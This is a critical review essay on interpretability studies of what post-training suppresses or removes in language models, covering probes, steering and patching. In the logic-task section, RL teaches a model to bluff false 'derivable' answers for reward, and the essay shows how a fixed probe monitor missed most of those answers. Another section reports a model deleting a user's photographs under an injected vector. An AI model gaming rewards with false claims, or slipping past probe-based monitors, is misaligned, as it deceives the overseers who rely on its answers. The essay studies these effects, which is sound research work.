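Shrivastava and Holtzman tested three tuned models: Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 2B from Google, and Yi-6B-Chat from the Chinese company 01.AI. They asked the models for 49 numerical attributes across four kinds of entity: 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented names. The questions ranged from a country's infant mortality to the share of a politician's statements that are lies. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, and an invented person has no real income or height.

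The probes' labels are therefore numbers that the models produced, and Shrivastava and Holtzman do not endorse them as facts. A probe that predicts a model's IQ figures for countries or occupations is evidence about what the model associates with each name, not about the people who live in the country or do the job.

Refusal rates ranged from an average of 48% for Yi to 88% for Gemma 2 2B, and they also varied by question. Gemma 2 9B always refused to estimate the percentage of fat people in a country but never refused to give its population, so of these two questions, only the first can test suppression in that model.

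Shrivastava and Holtzman used two prompting methods to elicit the refused answers. One method always produced a usable number, and the other did so about 81% of the time. They then fitted a separate regression at each layer to hidden states from the neutral sentence.

Results were best on average for countries, including correlations above 0.8 for average IQ. For occupations, Gemma 2 9B had correlations around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for a few, while the two smaller models did significantly worse, often reaching about 0.6. Results were much weaker for political leaders and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the elicited answers may vary too much for any one representation to match them, or that the models have no linear representation of these attributes.

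The weak results show that the method does not automatically produce high correlations. They also limit the conclusion, because a model may have a stable representation of Denmark or of dentists but produce an arbitrary number when made to give an estimate for someone it has little information about.

### How far the controls support the correlations

For each attribute, Shrivastava and Holtzman report the correlation at the layer that does best on the held-out entities. This inflates the figures, most of all for countries, which have the smallest test set. Suppose they held out a fifth of the countries, or 44, and the true correlation were 0.70 at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would show a correlation of about 0.84. With a true correlation of zero, it would show about 0.33. The errors are in fact far from independent, so the inflation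 is probably smaller. Layer selection could therefore exaggerate a real correlation, but it could not produce one of 0.8 where none existed.

They report neither a shuffled-label control nor a text-only baseline. The missing control matters less, because chance is unlikely to explain correlations this high on held-out countries. Without the baseline, it is unclear how much of the result depends on these particular models.

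Many attributes of countries also vary together, so the probe could be predicting IQ figures from a country's wealth. Researchers could check this by training a probe on infant mortality, which Gemma 2 9B refused to estimate only about 10% of the time, and testing it on the IQ answers. If the infant mortality probe did nearly as well as the IQ probe, the hidden states might contain a general representation of development and no separate IQ estimate. The model could then be constructing an IQ estimate only when prompted for one.

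### From the base model to the tuned model

To test whether the information came from pre-training, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes to predict the base models' answers from their hidden states. They asked the base models the questions without the eliciting prompts. They then applied the probes to the tuned models' hidden states and compared the predictions with the tuned models' elicited answers.

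On many attributes, the base probes predicted the tuned models' answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned models did. Results were again best for countries. Transfer was considerably worse in some cases, especially for political leaders and invented names, but probes trained on the tuned models often did badly in those cases too.

This suggests that some of the representations survived, but the design has a weakness. Shrivastava and Holtzman used the tuned model's answers as the held-out test set, so the same countries seem to be in both the training and test sets. With so few countries, a regression can come close to memorising the base model's answer for each one. If the tuned model's hidden state for Denmark still resembles the base model's, the probe will reproduce the old answer. The correlation would then be high whenever the two models gave similar answers, even if no general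 direction for IQ had survived. Training on half the countries and testing on the other half would rule this out.

A low correlation in the transfer test could mean either that the direction moved or that the model's estimates changed, because the tuned model has different hidden states and may also give different answers. Testing the base probe against the base model's answers for the same entities would help to separate these explanations. A high correlation does not mean that the estimates stayed the same, because correlation is unaffected by a constant shift or a change of scale, such as halving every estimate.

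### Agreement with pairwise choices

Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked the tuned models to compare entities, for example by choosing which of two countries had more income inequality. They again used a prompt to elicit answers that the models would usually refuse to give. For each kind of entity, they sampled 15,000 pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns a set of choices into one score per entity. It assumes that the probability of choosing entity $i$ over entity $j$ is

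$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two scores. They then measured how well the ranking by these scores matched the ranking by the probe's predictions.

For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for both the IQ of occupations and the percentage of women in them. The model refused 80% of the questions about IQ but only 10% of those about the percentage of women, so only the IQ estimates are mainly refused information.

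Countries agreed better than occupations on average. Sampling may explain part of this, because 15,000 pairs give each country about 135 comparisons, each occupation about 32 and each political leader about 13. The scores for leaders are much noisier as a result. Invented names were left out because the prompt failed to elicit choices.

Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information the probes read. However, the agreement is only a correlation, because they did not alter the hidden states to see whether the models' choices changed. They also give the example of a model advising someone in a supposedly low-IQ job to choose a less demanding course of study. The concern is plausible, but they did not test whether models give such advice.

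### Political leaning: where the probe came from

Tam's study of political leaning, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), does include interventions. Tam fitted the probe to the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 congressional tweets from 2016 to 2023. The cross-validated AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers and passed 0.92 by layer 14. Tam chose layer 18, where the AUC was 0.935, because the direction was stable there and an intervention could still affect the text through later layers. Choosing the layer for these reasons, rather than for the highest AUC, avoids inflating the reported score.

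With so many tweets, chance can't explain an AUC of 0.935, but it is less clear what information the probe uses. The probe used the last token's hidden state, which contains little about the rest of the tweet until attention has brought it in, so the low AUC in the earliest layers is not a text-only baseline. A bag-of-words classifier would use the whole tweet. Members of Congress also wrote hundreds of tweets each on average, so the score could be inflated unless each member's tweets stayed in one fold.

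When Tam asked the tuned model to name the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam interprets the gap between this figure and the probe's AUC as evidence that the model encodes more than its answers show. But accuracy and AUC are on different scales, and the probe was trained on labelled tweets while the model was given only the question. The gap is therefore not evidence that post-training suppressed anything.

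### The narrower range of partisan scores

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned models and projected the models' layer-18 hidden states onto the probe's direction. Some sentences were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others were about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. A positive projection is on the Republican side.

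| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 1.753 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Tuned | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The models' text changed in a similar way. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, by praising free enterprise and limited government in the Foundation's voice. It also used "we" when continuing a sentence about the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The tuned model described each organisation from the outside and listed its positions.

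Tam concedes that the base model's scores should not be read as measures of its partisanship, because the direction comes from the tuned model. Measuring that would require a probe fitted to the base model. The comparison shows that hidden states spread less along one fixed axis after post-training, but not how well either party could be recognised in the base model or whether that model's own partisan direction survived.

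The narrowing also depends partly on one prompt. The Heritage Foundation sentence produced the highest base score, nearly five standard deviations above the mean, and accounts for about 29% of the base model's variance. Without it, the standard deviation would still fall by a factor of nearly three, so the scores do narrow, but by less than the range suggests.

It is also unclear whether the narrowing is specific to politics. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It had 32,768 features and used 64 at a time. Across all 84 prompts, the base model activated 706 different features and the tuned model only 244. This suggests that the tuned model's hidden states had become more alike in general. If Tam gave the tuned model its prompts in a chat template, every prompt would end in the same template tokens,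 which could be part of the cause. Projecting the same hidden states onto unrelated directions would show whether the partisan axis narrowed more than others.

The tuned model's average score is another reason for caution. It was 0.169 for neutral text, higher than the 0.080 average for Republican tweets. Tam traces most of the score to a constant in the autoencoder and most of the remainder to a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, a style that was more common in the Republican tweets. The direction therefore partly measures style, which post-training changes a great deal.

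### Has post-training severed the causal pathway?

Tam argues that post-training leaves partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the text the model writes. The argument rests on steering, which adds a feature's direction to the hidden state at layer 18 while the model writes. Tam identified features by reading the tweets that activated them most. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration and another to progressive advocacy. Tam steered both models along these two features, three style features, and the full partisan direction, using 12 prompts and five strengths.

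The tuned model's text stayed neutral when Tam steered it along the political features. But steering clearly reversed the base model's leaning in only one of the paper's three political examples, where the model ridiculed diversity programmes. In the other two, Tam steered towards progressive advocacy on prompts that the base model already completed in a progressive way without steering.

The political features are also a small part of the partisan direction. At the strongest setting, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, compared with 12.00 for the full direction. A tuned model that ignores this feature may still respond to the rest of the direction. Steering shifts the partisan score equally in both models because adding a vector changes a projection by the same amount in any model. Tam takes the equal shift to mean that the tuned model's representation still responds,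 but the arithmetic would produce the same shift either way.

The strongest evidence against a severed pathway comes from Tam's earlier experiments, which steered the tuned model along the full direction on 150 prompts. When steered left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective". When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the words to a real Republican congressman, apparently without any source. Steering also affected some prompts with no explicit political content. For example, when asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right.

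The two sets of results may differ because of steering strength. The earlier experiments scaled the push to 15–30% of the hidden state's length, while the later ones used fixed amounts. The prompt format may matter too. In the earlier examples, the tuned model continued the sentences much as a base model would, and one continuation was partisan even after Tam removed the partisan direction. In the later examples, it often restarted the sentence and wrote a typical chatbot answer. The tuned model may be neutral mainly when it responds as an assistant.

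The later study suggests that post-training made the text less sensitive to some partisan features under the conditions it tested, but not that those features can no longer affect the text.

### Toxicity: bypassed, but not by a few neurons

The idea that preference training bypasses an ability without removing it owes much to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). They studied GPT-2 medium, an already old model with 355 million parameters. Before any preference training, they fitted a linear probe to its last-layer hidden states, averaged over all tokens, to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments. The probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments, though this is hard to judge without knowing what share of them were toxic.

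They used the probe mainly to find the parts of the model that produce toxic text. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for the current input, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Those closest to it raised the probability of swear words and insults.

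Lee and colleagues then applied DPO using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between old and new values throughout the model. The toxic neurons' vectors remained, but the neurons were less active because small changes spread over many earlier neurons had shifted the hidden states away from the region that activates the toxic ones. When Lee and colleagues scaled up the input weights of just seven toxic neurons, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

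Later work supports the conclusion that the ability remains, but it doesn't support the emphasis on a few neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B). In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to those neurons' post-DPO averages. If DPO lowered toxicity by reducing these neurons' activations, this change should have lowered it about as much as DPO did.

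| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the reduction from 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The original explanation works best for GPT-2 medium, the model it was based on, and even there it accounts for only about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from tiny changes across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the others pushed more. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama and Gemma. This test had an advantage over DPO because it left out the changes that increased toxicity.

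Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities. Both studies support this for the training they examined, one narrow DPO run on a model without general post-training. Their evidence concerns weights and neuron activations. The probes came from the models before DPO, so the studies do not measure whether the hidden states distinguish toxic text as well after DPO as before.

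### Race: a case where post-training seems to reduce a representation

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against the general claim that post-training leaves attributes intact. The study compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3 on 9,232 prompts adapted from psychological tests of racial stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, "black" was more related to a weapon and "white" to a harmless object. Implicit prompts asked it to assign "black" and "white" to two words, such as "grenade" and "walkman". Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or for pleasant and unpleasant things.

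In the 70-billion-parameter version, explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned one. Implicit bias, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word, rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50% on this measure.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the tuned model often fails to interpret "black" and "white" as races when the context is ambiguous, so it does not apply what it has learned about avoiding racial bias. Results with personal names fit this explanation. The tuned model scored only 38.5% when the implicit prompts used names associated with Black and white Americans, such as DeShawn and Jake.

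They tested the explanation in the 8-billion-parameter versions by activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted them into a question asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or color. They then measured how much each answer's probability changed, averaged over the layers from which the hidden states came. The race-blind score is the difference:

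$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the inserted hidden states favoured "color", and a negative one that they favoured "race".

| Implicit prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", ambiguous | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

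The tuned model's score for the ambiguous words was almost the same as when the prompt described them as colors. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tuned model had largely stopped representing race in that context, while the base model represented both meanings. The results for the names show that the tuned model had not lost the concept of race altogether.

The base model's scores stay near zero both when the prompt describes the words as colors and when it uses names that clearly suggest a race. A sensitive test should have separated these cases. Each model answered the question about its own hidden states, and a base model may be poor at answering multiple-choice questions about an inserted vector. Part of the difference between −0.022 and 0.188 could therefore come from how well each model answers rather than from what its hidden states contain.

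Sun and colleagues also used verbal readouts, in which a model describes an inserted hidden state in its own words. On implicit prompts, the tuned model produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. But post-training alters the text generation that produces these descriptions, so a tuned model may avoid writing about race even when a hidden state represents it. The results for explicit prompts suggest that this concern is real, because race-related descriptions also fell by 60% on those prompts even though the patching test gave the tuned model a nearly neutral score of 0.005.

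### What the race interventions add

Interventions provide stronger evidence that how the model interprets the words matters. Sun and colleagues took hidden states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into implicit prompts. In the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. The later layers can therefore still use information about race when earlier layers supply it.

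Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous use of "black" and "white" led to a statement about race. Implicit bias fell to 42.4%, and explicit bias also fell. But many of the training statements described discrimination or unequal treatment, so the model may have learned to discuss unfairness as well as to recognise race. It also failed to give a clear answer in up to 17% of responses on one benchmark, depending on which layers the researchers trained, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning.

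The bias scores could largely reflect associations with colors rather than racial stereotypes. The tuned 70-billion-parameter model paired "black" with the negative word 91.4% of the time in ambiguous prompts, and 93.6% of the time when a prompt told it to treat "black" and "white" purely as colors. Sun and colleagues count any association that a reader could plausibly take as racial, which is a reasonable way to measure possible harm but doesn't show where the association comes from.

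None of these tests used a linear probe, so a probe might still recover race from the tuned model's hidden states in ambiguous prompts. Researchers could check this by training one probe on each model to separate clearly racial uses of the words from clear uses as colors, then applying both probes to the ambiguous prompts. If only the tuned model's probe classified those prompts as being about color, this would support Sun and colleagues' interpretation without relying on the models to describe themselves. If the tuned model's probe still detected race, the failure would be in how the model uses that information.

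### What "retained" means in each study

Each study uses a different kind of evidence for what post-training kept or lost.

| Study | What remained or changed | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | Elicited estimates are still predictable from a neutral prompt | Refitted and transferred probes | No intervention, and possibly the same entities in training and transfer tests |
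| Tam | A partisan direction exists in the tuned model, but some of its features affect the text less | One probe and steering | No probe fitted to the base model |
| Lee and colleagues | Neurons that promote toxic words are still there but less active | Weights, activations and changes to a few neurons | No probe fitted after DPO |
| Yang and colleagues | The ability to produce toxic text remains under many small changes | Patching neuron activations | No probe fitted after DPO |
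| Sun and colleagues | The concept of race remains, but ambiguous words activate it less | Patching, verbal readouts and interventions | No linear probe |

Shrivastava and Holtzman mainly use "retained" to mean that a model still encodes information. Lee et al. and Yang et al. found that models retain the ability to produce certain text, which is a property of the weights. A model could keep that ability even if its hidden states for a particular prompt contained little trace of toxicity. These results therefore don't predict that a probe for a refused estimate would succeed, although papers on suppressed information often cite the toxicity work as support.

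The race results are compatible with retention in the sense of ability, because the tuned model still associates names with race and responds when researchers supply a racial meaning. Tuning seems to have changed when the concept becomes active. Shrivastava and Holtzman's neutral sentence tests only one context for each entity, and a high score there does not guarantee that the same information is present when the model gives career advice or assesses a job application. Claims that an attribute survived post-training should therefore name the prompts on which researchers found it.

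## Evidence on states: truth, answerability, task outcomes and the model's own condition

Some states, unlike refused estimates, have labels that researchers can check. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules, and a phone's screen shows whether a tap worked. When a model's answer contradicts such a label, researchers can test whether a probe still predicts the label correctly.

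### A logic task that rewards a false answer

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model to decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. Suppose the goal is D, the facts are A and B, and the rules are "C follows from A and B" and "D follows from C". D is then derivable. If the second rule instead reads "D follows from F", and nothing establishes F, D is underivable. Bottman and Oblomkov made each underivable problem by changing one condition in one rule of a derivable problem. The two versions have the same facts, number of rules and length, so the model can't use any of these to tell them apart.

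The model also has to justify its answer, with a proof if the goal is derivable or a complete list of what can be derived if it isn't. A program checks the justification. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, $b = 0.6$ for answering "derivable" without one, $r$ for answering "underivable" with a correct list, and 0 for answering "underivable" with an incorrect list.

On an underivable problem, the false answer "derivable" therefore always earns 0.6. The true answer earns $r$ only if the list is correct, which at the start happened with probability $p = 0.77$. In one setting $r$ was 0.621, so the true answer earned about 0.48 on average. With GRPO, if $k$ answers in a group of $n$ are false, the expected advantage of a false answer (its reward minus the group's average) is

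$$A_{\text{false}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

This is positive whenever $pr < b$ and the group contains both kinds of answer, so training produces more false answers, which Bottman and Oblomkov call bluffs. At this setting, the share of underivable problems the model answered correctly fell from 99% to 0% within 60 training steps.

Before reinforcement learning, a logistic probe fitted to hidden states at the last prompt token classified 99% of held-out problems correctly at layer 27. Its training data was 70% of a set of 800 problems. The same probe was then applied to ten trained models that answered at most 1% of underivable problems correctly, and a new probe was also fitted to each trained model.

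| Measure on held-out problems | Models that nearly always answered "derivable" | Models that still answered mostly correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe, AUC | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Old probe, accuracy at its original cutoff | 51–73% | 91–99.6% |
| Refitted probe, accuracy | 97.5–98.8% | 97.5–99.6% |
| Old probe's average score, underivable problems | +2 to +13 | −18 to −9 |

The old probe classes a problem as derivable if it scores above 0. In the ten models, underivable problems had moved above this cutoff but still scored well below derivable ones, which averaged +22 to +27. The probe could therefore still rank the problems, but it classed 55–98% of the underivable ones as derivable. Anyone monitoring these models with the old cutoff would have missed most of the false answers.

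The probe may partly detect the answer the model is about to give, since the model's answers almost always matched the truth when Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe. The scores' movement past the cutoff supports this. But the ten models gave nearly every problem the same answer, so the answers alone can't explain an AUC above 0.9. The hidden states still differed between derivable and underivable problems, even if only by a weaker leaning towards "derivable" on the underivable ones. This is a harder test than the one Du and colleagues' truthfulness direction passed, because their tuned models still gave true answers.

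The ability to answer correctly also came back in some runs. With a slightly higher $r$, one model's accuracy on underivable problems fell to 6% at step 80 and recovered to 81% by step 120, because its lists had become accurate enough for the true answer to earn more reward. On problems that needed longer proofs, the original probe was only 90% accurate, and its AUC was 0.90 to 0.95 in six models that had stopped answering correctly.

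The reward came from a program, not from human feedback, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately designed the program to reward unproved claims. They started with a 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on this task, so the distinction may have come from that fine-tuning and not from pre-training. RLHF could plausibly have a similar effect, because human raters can also reward claims they can't check, but this experiment does not test that.

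### Questions that have no answer

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of answerable factual questions. Afterwards, the model was much more likely to invent answers instead of admitting ignorance when given unanswerable questions from FalseQA, which rest on false premises.

Shi and colleagues refitted logistic probes to the fine-tuned model, and these separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning also kept a high AUC when applied to the fine-tuned model without retraining. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognise the limits of its knowledge but has become worse at expressing this.

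The probe results support a narrower conclusion, because a question with a false premise is unanswerable for everyone. A probe can succeed by detecting that the premise is odd, without any information about what this particular model knows. The wording of the questions might also help the probe. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a stricter design, applying a probe for unanswerable questions to a different domain without changing the probe's weights or scaling. A probe that had learned the style of one dataset should do badly on that test.

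Shi and colleagues also cite how quickly the behaviour returned as evidence. When they retrained the fine-tuned model on examples that included admissions of ignorance, its honesty score recovered substantially after only 60 updates. But a model can raise this kind of score by refusing more questions, whether or not they are answerable. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of refusals that are correct with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question scores 67%.

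In their final comparison, this retraining raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5% to 68.6%. The model refused more often but was no better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, since the gap between its refusal rates on the two fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 points. If the questions were evenly split between the two types, refusals would have risen from about 50% to 86% on unanswerable questions and from about 27% to 65% on answerable ones.

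Their own repair method gives better evidence. It resets selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them slightly to fit the rest of the network. On questions about concepts that don't exist, this increased the gap in refusal rates from 13.8 to 35.8 points. The gap also grew on three other benchmarks but fell to 17.6 points on FalseQA. A partial reset could hardly have worked so well on the benchmarks where the gap grew if fine-tuning had destroyed the distinction throughout the network.

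Here the original post-training had taught the model to admit ignorance, and later supervised fine-tuning on ordinary questions weakened that behavior. This is the reverse of the training effect in most claims about RLHF.

### Whether an agent's last step worked

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) examined models that make quick decisions for software agents, such as whether to stop or continue, by choosing among fixed options in a single pass. Their input includes a record of the agent's actions and a description of its current surroundings, which can conflict. For example, the record might list turning on Wi-Fi as done while the screen shows that it is still off.

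The researchers built 6,175 test inputs from phone tasks, ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They varied the record and the surroundings separately. When a step had failed but was recorded as a success, four models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53–100% of cases.

For the three models with accessible hidden states, they trained probes to predict whether the step had worked. They chose the layer using only the training data and tested the probes on apps, tasks and shopping goals left out of training. The table compares the AUC of these probes with the AUCs of the model's own score for the option that assumes success and of a classifier trained on the input text.

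| Setting | Model's own score | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.63–0.69 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores show little about the models, because failure is obvious from the text. ALFWorld, for instance, prints "Nothing happens". The phone results are more informative, because the probes beat the text classifier by about 0.2. The probes still reached 0.74 to 0.79 when every record contained a claim of success, while the models' own scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.61.

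As in Tam's study of political leaning, only the probe had labelled examples, and the model's score was about what to do next, not whether the last step had worked. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues partly dealt with this by also asking the models directly about the step's success. On phones, the direct answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the probes. The researchers also fine-tuned one model on phone examples. On records containing a claim of success, its output then reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the original model's probe, so the output could express the distinction once the model was trained to do so.

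They used activation patching to find where in the network the record overrides the screen. In a 32-layer model, copying the hidden state at the decision position from a matched phone input at layer 24 restored 60% of the effect of changing the screen, but only 25% of the effect of adding a false claim. At layer 30, it restored 62% of the claim's effect. This suggests that a middle-layer probe reads the screen's contents before the record has had its full effect. The analysis included only pairs of inputs that noticeably changed the model's decision, and changing the screen had very little effect on most of this model's decisions.

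The Qwen3.5-4B base model already had the same bias before the decision training. A claim of success raised its log-probability of stopping by 0.51, while a screen that showed success raised it by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. No one had trained this model to hide failures, so the gap between probe and output is no more evidence of suppression here than it was for Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions.

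The probes' performance also depended heavily on the data used to fit them. A probe trained on artificial phone examples had an AUC of only 0.63 on real screens. In live tests on WebShop, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues blocked purchases when a probe detected a failed step. A probe fitted to their constructed examples blocked 95% of purchases and lowered the agent's success rate from 8.5% to 2.5%, while one fitted to a few hundred inputs from the same agent raised the success rate to 13.5%.

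### The problem of labelling a model's own condition

No program or screening test can confirm that a language model is sad or in pain. Researchers still need labels to train a probe for such a condition, and each available source has a weakness. If they use the model's self-reports, they can't use the probe to check whether those reports are accurate. If they tell the model to act sad or add a "sadness" vector to its hidden states, the label shows only that they did so, not that the model is sad.

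High probe accuracy on any of these labels does not establish that the model has the condition in the ordinary sense. In these studies, words such as "pain" and "wellbeing" refer to directions in hidden states, and the results do not settle whether models have experiences.

### Injected pain that models do not report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a "pain" direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg published earlier that year. The direction is based on the difference between average hidden states for sentences about pain and for matched sentences about fear, sadness and other conditions. Ferrara added it to the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, while each processed a neutral task and generated an answer. In a new turn, Ferrara asked each model whether anything had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness,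 fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing.

Because an altered answer might reveal the emotion by itself, Ferrara ran a text-only control, showing the model the same transcript without adding any vector. Other controls used no vector at all, or random vectors scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain vector did.

The two smaller models, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training to stop it denying feelings, almost never named pain. Each was tested with three wordings at four strengths, and the rate was zero in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, the model named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 for the text-only control. Qwen2.5-32B, with and without similar extra training, never named it in 2,880 trials.

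A linear probe at the last token before the report separated pain from sadness with 98–100% balanced accuracy, compared with 58–77% when only the altered text was available. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain vector injected, 29% with a sadness vector and none without a vector.

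### Why an injected state is easy to decode

The probe's accuracy is partly a result of the experimental design. Suppose a researcher takes the same hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ and adds $\mathbf{v}_{\text{pain}}$ in one run and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{sad}}$ in another. The probe's scores then differ by

$$\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{pain}}) - \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{sad}}) = \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{v}_{\text{pain}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{sad}})$$

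This difference is the same for every prompt. If the vectors are large enough, some $\mathbf{w}$ will separate the two runs perfectly, whatever the vectors mean.

Ferrara made the test somewhat harder by reading a position to which the main experiment added no vector, so attention had to carry the information there. In a seven-way test on Llama, the probe was 37–46% accurate up to the layer where Ferrara added the vector, using only what the altered words revealed, and over 99% accurate at every later layer. In a similar test with five conditions, one of them a meaningless random vector, accuracy was 94–99.7% across the three models. High decodability therefore shows that the network passed the intervention along, which it could do even when the vector had no emotional meaning.

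The label "pain" is also uncertain. Ferrara added the pain vector to Llama while it completed prompts ending in "I feel:". At the strength closest to the earlier study's, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but none mentioned physical pain. When an unaltered model read answers that other models had written under a strong pain vector, it often classed them as sad. A model may therefore have failed to choose "pain" because the word poorly describes what the vector does.

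### A missing route or a trained silence?

Models might fail to report the injected vector because post-training taught them to deny having feelings. They might also lack a mechanism for turning such a vector into a report. Ferrara's results are some evidence against trained denial being the whole explanation. The extra training against denial made Qwen2.5-7B much more likely to report a pattern, but the model still did not name pain. Under one wording, it described the pattern as non-emotional in 90–96% of trials, even when Ferrara had added no vector.

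Timing also doesn't explain why the models rarely named pain. Ferrara kept the vector active while the model read the question and answered it. At about the strength used in the earlier study, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At the highest strength, Llama named it in 38% of trials, but it also identified pain in 38% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the vector was probably biasing all its judgements about emotion.

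Ferrara then trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to report the vectors. The training transcripts had identical text in every condition, so the answer was available only from the hidden states. The adapters were correct on all 40 held-out tasks. In another test, adapters trained on six directions almost never identified five new ones. Qwen2.5-7B's adapter reported sadness as pain every time. The adapters seem to have learned particular vectors rather than restored a general ability to report vectors that post-training had blocked. However, the training never rewarded the new labels, which may also explain the failure.

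A better test of suppression would compare a base model with its tuned version. Ferrara tested only tuned models, but a base model may not follow the reporting question well enough to give a clear result. Post-training could also have the opposite effect. Ferrara cites work by Macar and colleagues, which found that the ability to detect injected concepts emerges from preference training.

### Numerical self-reports and the effect of asking

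Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared probes with self-reports of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in ordinary conversations. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and injected nothing in the main experiment. To get labels, they told each model to act out opposite conditions, such as sad and happy, while answering neutral questions. Each probe's direction is the difference between the mean activations under the two conditions, with each component scaled by how much it varied.

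Each model took part in 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, the researchers asked it to rate a state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so that they did not affect later turns. They calculated the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{9} P(k)}$$

The ratings had little connection with the probe scores for the response just before the question. The two had a significant positive association in 13 of 32 combinations of model and state, and in those 13 the probe scores explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Probe scores at the token where the answer to the rating question begins had a significant positive association with the ratings in 19 combinations, and explained an average of 13.6% of the variation in those.

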